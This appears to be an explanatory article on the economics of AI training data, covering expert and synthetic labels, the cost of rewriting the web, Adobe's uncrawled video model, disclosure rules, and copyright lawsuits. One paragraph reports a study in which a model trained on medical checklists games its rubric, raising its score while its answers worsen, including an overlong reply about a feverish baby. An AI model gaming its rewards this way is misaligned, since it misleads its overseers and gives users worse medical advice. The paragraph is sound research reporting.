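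The doctors' work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or $2.16 a question, at $24 an hour. If the 632 hours include the original choices as well as the corrections and reviews, each step took a doctor about a minute. At $86 an hour, the same work would have cost about $54,000.

Gunjal and colleagues also found that models write better rubrics when they have a good answer to work from. In their medical experiment, the model-written rubrics that had matched the physicians' were based on reference answers. When rubrics were written without those answers, the score after training fell from 35.9 to 32.0 percent. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells human data, so they had no commercial reason to find that a model could match the physicians.

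Other results favour models more clearly. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model's criteria for creative writing helped other models revise their work about as well as human-curated criteria did, or slightly better. *MolmoWeb* (2026) reports that models learning to use websites gained more from recordings of other models than from recordings of people doing the same tasks. One difference is that people scrolled by varying amounts, while the recorded models always scrolled by a full screen, which may be easier to learn.

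Creative writing also shows why it matters how researchers test a judge. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that 14 language models agreed with people only 53.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, on pairs of texts where the choice was a matter of taste. *LitBench* (2025) found that the best general-purpose model agreed with readers on 73 percent of pairs of stories, and that a much smaller model trained on readers' preferences agreed on 78 percent. Those preferences came from Reddit, which was evidently a useful guide to which stories people like, even though it was a poor guide to helpfulness.

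### From simple labels to expert work

Spending on people can rise even as models take over most labelling. Suppose a developer buys a million simple comparisons from people at $1.30 each, for $1.3 million, and then switches to a model that makes them for 1 cent each. Its chatbot's remaining mistakes are in subjects such as drug interactions, where neither the model nor an ordinary annotator can spot them reliably, so it orders 5,000 questions with rubrics from experts at $400 each, for $2 million. The developer now spends over 50 percent more on people, although they produce 99.5 percent fewer items.

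Some research supports this division of work. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a method in which several models label the same material and experts review only the cases where the models disagree. The models use the experts' comments to revise the labelling instructions, and the revised instructions worked better than ones experts had developed by hand.

Experts are also useful for testing, because a model that games its training rubrics can get worse without its rubric score falling. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a small model on medical checklists raised its score for covering the listed points from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether it stated an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of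 the doctors' criteria for that case. The test needed experts only to write the criteria, because a model applied them.

These studies show why a developer might shift spending to experts, but not how many have done so. Vendors' rapid revenue growth fits this explanation, but their total revenue doesn't show whether customers bought fewer simple labels. Vendors also benefit from presenting expert work as indispensable. Mehta and colleagues, for example, argue that synthetic tasks may have artificial patterns that limit what a model learns from them, but they did not test this by training a model on a synthetic version of Surge's simulated shop.

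Developers are already automating some of this harder work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how AI agents built thousands of simulated workplaces, filled them with files and databases, and wrote the tasks and rubrics. The developers checked whether different models gave the same verdict to find ambiguous criteria, and used one of their own models to grade the results during training. Comparing models' verdicts is an easy way to find unclear wording, but it can't reveal a requirement that all the models have missed.

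## Paid data compared with scraped data

The models that judge answers and build simulated workplaces first learned to write from scraped text, so synthetic data still depends indirectly on scraping. A developer that wanted to stop scraping altogether would need another source for all its pre-training data.

Suppose a developer orders 10 trillion words of new text, about the scale on which large language models train. If writers produce 1,000 words an hour for $5 an hour, each word costs half a cent. The order takes 10 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 5 million people, and costs $50 billion, excluding the cost of checking the text.

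Post-training needs far less data than pre-training. OpenAI's contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts to train InstructGPT. Even 100,000 expert answers at $100 each would cost only $10 million. The same $10 million would buy 0.02 percent of the pre-training text at half a cent a word.

| Use | What scraping supplies | How far paid data can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of language models | Trillions of words | Hardly at all with new writing; partly with licensed text |
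| Pre-training of image and video generators | Often a billion or more pictures | Largely, for a company with access to big archives |
| Post-training | Little of what developers need | Developers already rely on paid and synthetic data |
| Robot control | Video of people, but no motor commands | Developers already pay for the missing recordings |
| Test sets | Thousands of pictures or documents | Fully, at a cost like that of Sony AI's FHIBE |

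### What it would cost to write the web again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, made a similar calculation for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They took the cost of training each model from earlier research that added up hardware, energy and, for some models, researchers' salaries. Then they estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the same number of words:

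cost of data = number of words ÷ 1,800 words an hour × $3.85 an hour

Kandpal and Raffel assume a writing speed of 30 words a minute, which is slow for typing but leaves no time for thought. They say their own paper took considerably longer than the roughly two hours this speed implies. For the wage, they use the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. Together these assumptions give a cost of about a fifth of a cent a word, or $21 billion for 10 trillion words.

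For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times. In the results, the ratio is 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which is above that range. The ratio depends on the price of computing as well as the amount of text. If a developer halves the cost of training on the same words, the ratio doubles, even though the text took no more work to write.

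Kandpal and Raffel call their cost estimate extremely conservative, which is true of its price per word. By their method, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150 and the Encyclopaedia Britannica $85,560. The encyclopaedia's 15th edition actually cost $32 million excluding printing, almost 400 times as much. At that rate, about 80 cents a word, 10 trillion words would cost $8 trillion.

The word count is less conservative. Kandpal and Raffel define a dataset's value as the cost of making an equally useful one, but their estimate is for one of the same length. Scraped text contains advertisements, near-copies of the same page and software-generated text, which nobody would pay to have written again. Kandpal and Raffel also cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality. A developer could then order 2.5 trillion words instead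 of 10 trillion, which at half a cent a word would reduce the bill from $50 billion to $12.5 billion. If five developers shared the text and split the bill equally, each would pay $2.5 billion, which a few companies could afford.

A more basic objection is that replacement cost differs from market value, as Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge when they list market price and expected benefits as other ways to value data. Replacement cost is the most a sensible buyer would pay for a text, since the buyer could commission an equally useful one for that amount. The price can be far lower, because a blogger has already written the post and may accept almost anything for it, and a developer can leave out any one post without harming the model. A publisher with a large archive can bargain much harder, which is why News Corp obtained a deal worth as much as $250 million, while Kandpal and Raffel know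 of no payment to people who wrote ordinary web text.

Neither the low market price of text nor the high cost of replacing it proves how much its writers are owed. Market prices are an unreliable measure because developers took most of the text without asking for a price. On the value of what is learned from text, Kandpal and Raffel consider an engineer who learns a programming language from a blog post, speeds up the company's software and wins a promotion. Few people would say that the engineer owes the blogger a share of the raise. The comparison is weaker for a language model, which can write posts that compete with the blogger's. Kandpal and Raffel's figures establish that almost no developer could commission an entire pre-training collection of today's size.

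### Adobe's model without crawling

Scraped pictures and video are easier to replace. Adobe put Firefly Video Model 2 on the European market on 20 August 2026. In its public summary of the training data, Adobe reports more than a billion images and between 10,000 and a million hours of video, and says it did not crawl the web. It licensed existing material, had creators and production teams around the world film new footage, and generated synthetic images and video. It also searched museum, education and photo-sharing sites for limited amounts of material in the public domain or under a similarly free licence.

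Adobe doesn't say how much of the video was newly filmed. It could be anything from a few hundred hours to most of the video. At Adobe's average 2024 price of $2.62 a minute, 10,000 hours would cost about $1.6 million and a million hours about $157 million. A large company could pay either sum, so price alone doesn't narrow the range. Commissioning a billion images could cost far more, up to nearly $11 billion at the price FHIBE's vendors charged.

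Licensed training data is easier to get for image generators than for chatbots because large image archives already exist. Adobe runs a stock library, and a competitor can license one from Shutterstock or Getty Images. No comparable archive of licensed text includes all the subjects a chatbot has to cover, from plumbing to medieval history.

"No crawling" doesn't rule out indirect use of scraped data. Adobe lists Firefly Image Model 5, unreleased in-house models and vendors' models as sources of its synthetic data, but the summary doesn't cover what the vendors' models were trained on. If one of them was trained on scraped pictures, those pictures have influenced Firefly indirectly. Adobe also didn't publish a comparison of the model with a version trained on crawled video, so the summary shows that a company can build a commercial video generator this way, but not how much quality it gives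 up.

### What developers have to disclose

Adobe published these details under Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, which also required Anthropic's summary. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the rule already covers new models, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for those released before August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office could enforce the rule only from August 2026.

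The European Commission's six-page template for describing training data has no separate section for commissioned photographs or video, and it puts human labels under other sources without a field of their own. Adobe describes its new footage in a general note on content types. Under private datasets, it mentions only material licensed from "global creators and content providers", which could mean an old archive or a film shot to order.

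Adobe answered "No" to the template's question about whether it had used other sources. A video generator needs captions, and the answer doesn't show where they came from. Models may have written them, Adobe's suppliers may have delivered them with the footage, or Adobe may not have thought paid labelling worth reporting. A reader can learn very little from a correctly completed template about how much human work went into a model.

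At first, many companies published no summary. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five, mostly from small open-source teams. In March, their article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that had published none. The approach of enforcement evidently prompted more companies to publish. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin released *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since raised the count to 80 summaries found and 46 missing.

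The lab grades each summary separately on transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and usefulness (whether people can find the information and act on it).

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Adobe Firefly (version not given) | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
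| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades assess companies' documents, not how fairly the companies obtained their data. A team that trains on openly licensed text has less to hide and faces fewer possible lawsuits. Still, the lab reported in August that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them, and that most users of Common Crawl did not identify which version they had used. Without that information, a photographer can't find out whether a model was trained on their pictures.

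California has a similar law, in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a summary covering 12 subjects, including the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic named no datasets. Both companies listed "human-generated training data" as a general category, without giving its size or naming its vendors. The law requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't specify how detailed it must be.

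### Fair use and the incentive to pay

Vague disclosures also protect developers in court, where authors and publishers are disputing whether training on their work without permission is legal. In the United States, that depends on whether the training counts as fair use. If courts reject that defence, licensed and commissioned data become much more attractive, even at high prices.

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, released an analysis concluding that some training would be fair use and some would not. It placed research among the uses most likely to qualify, and among the least likely it placed copying great numbers of works, especially from pirate sites, to make commercial products that compete with them. The Office also argued that a model could harm authors by flooding the market with works similar to theirs, even if it copied none of their own closely. It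 recommended letting licensing deals develop without government intervention. Courts don't have to follow its advice.

Two Californian judges ruled the next month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought, but not build a library from pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales, but he thought the flooding argument could win with better evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both rulings depended on the facts of each case, so neither settles the question for other developers.

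Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that a judge approved the deal on 20 July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files.

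The payment does not license Anthropic to train on the books. Authors gave up only claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025, and can still sue over its models' output. The Associated Press says the books were used to train Claude, but the Authors Guild reports Anthropic's statement that it used none of the pirated files to train its commercially released language models. The settlement therefore puts a price on pirating books but does not establish what a licence to train on them would cost.

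The table compares that price with other ways of getting a 70,000-word novel. The $20 for a copy is an assumption.

| How a developer gets the text | Cost |
|---|---|
| Buys a printed copy, excluding scanning | $20 |
| Pays for a new text at Kandpal and Raffel's rate | $150 |
| Pays for a new text at half a cent a word | $350 |
| Uses a pirated copy and settles on Anthropic's terms | About $3,000 |
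| Loses in court | From $750 for ordinary infringement, up to $150,000 |

Under Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*, developers can legally buy a copy of a book for training, which costs less than licensing the book from its author or commissioning a new one. The ruling therefore encourages them to try buying first. At $20 each, one copy of every book in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million.

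*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* supports the opposite conclusion. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the September 2026 ruling was the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. The evidence of harm was much more direct than in the Meta case. Montgomery-Reeves notes that some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross, and that Thomson Reuters was training its own AI search tool on the same headnotes.

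In the largest pending case, publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November the two sides were waiting for a ruling that could decide the fair-use question without a trial. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. If all of them qualified for the $750 minimum, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe $8.1 billion. A developer that put its chance of losing such a case at 20 percent would have reason to spend up to about $1.6 billion on licences to avoid the risk.

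The federal government told the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose the developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. But the Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, argues in its brief that "robust licensing markets" for AI training already exist. If they do, unlicensed copying would deprive owners of fees they could have earned.

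Judges disagree about whether lost training fees count as harm. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count them, because the owner is entitled to a fee only if training needs permission, which is the question the court has to answer. Bibas did count harm to a potential market for training data in the Ross case. If his view prevails, each licence a developer signs will make unlicensed copying slightly harder to defend, because it is further evidence that the market exists. That gives developers a reason either to license widely or, if they are willing to take the legal risk, to license nothing.

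European law, by contrast, generally lets companies copy lawfully accessible material for data mining unless the owner has opted out. A photographer who objects has to opt out in a form that a crawler can read. Adobe reports that it didn't rely on this exception for Firefly Video Model 2.

### Contributors who withdraw

Scraping is cheap only as long as people keep publishing. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash, a website where people offer their pictures for anyone to use for free, released 25,000 of these pictures as a dataset for AI, including commercial use. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) tested how photographers reacted by comparing those whose work was in the dataset with others on the site.

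The affected photographers left at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new pictures much more slowly. Professionals and successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs. The variety and novelty of new contributions also changed, which matters to developers because adding more pictures of a common subject, such as sunsets, does little to improve a model.

These photographers had already given their pictures away, so losing a fee wasn't why they withdrew. Some may have feared competition, and others may have disliked the new use. The study doesn't show whether payment would have stopped them from withdrawing, or whether people who publish text react the same way. It also dates from before the public had seen good image generators. Photographers who know what such programs can do might react more strongly.

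Kandpal and Raffel cite a study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that more and more websites were using robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to keep out AI developers. Crawlers can ignore the file, and there is evidence that some do. But as the best photographers and publishers stop offering their work for free or block access to it, a developer that wants recent, high-quality material has more reason to pay for it.

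### Who can afford to pay

Payment favours large developers because small developers have to pay the same price for a dataset. A $50 million archive licence is half a percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $10 billion a year, but five years' revenue for a start-up that makes $10 million. If the larger company's licence is exclusive, the start-up can't use the archive even after it has grown, and the public gets fewer competing models from the same work.

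Kandpal and Raffel compared their estimates of what the training text would have cost with the annual revenues of ten organisations that had trained language models. The text would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the organisations, and more than their entire revenue for three. Kandpal and Raffel accept the objection that compulsory payment could strengthen the biggest companies. A broad victory for fair use would let a university train on the same public text as Google, but the university would still lack Google's computers, user data and budget for experts.

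Money from licensing deals doesn't necessarily reach the people who wrote the text either. Reddit sells OpenAI access to discussions that its users wrote without pay, and it sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly taking them without permission.

Academics and small developers can train on openly licensed text. Collections such as Common Corpus and the Common Pile contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words in the public domain or free to reuse. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 7 billion parameters on the Common Pile and found them competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. The result shows that a small team can build a useful language model without a licensing budget or a fair-use defence. It doesn't show that open text is enough for a leading chatbot, because those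 Llama models were already about two years old.

Organisations can also share the data they pay for. Sony AI lets other researchers test their models on FHIBE, and Ai2 publishes the captions and clicks it bought. Universities that could not have afforded to commission this data can then use it for free, but such releases depend on an organisation willing to pay for data its competitors will also get.

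Royalties would make payment easier for small developers, because they would pay a share of their revenue instead of a large sum in advance. At 5 percent, a start-up with revenue of $2 million would owe $100,000. Kandpal and Raffel see two practical obstacles. Most web pages don't identify their authors in a form that software can read, so the developer wouldn't know whom to pay. And measuring exactly how much one text contributed would require retraining the model without it. Faster methods give only estimates, which authors could dispute.
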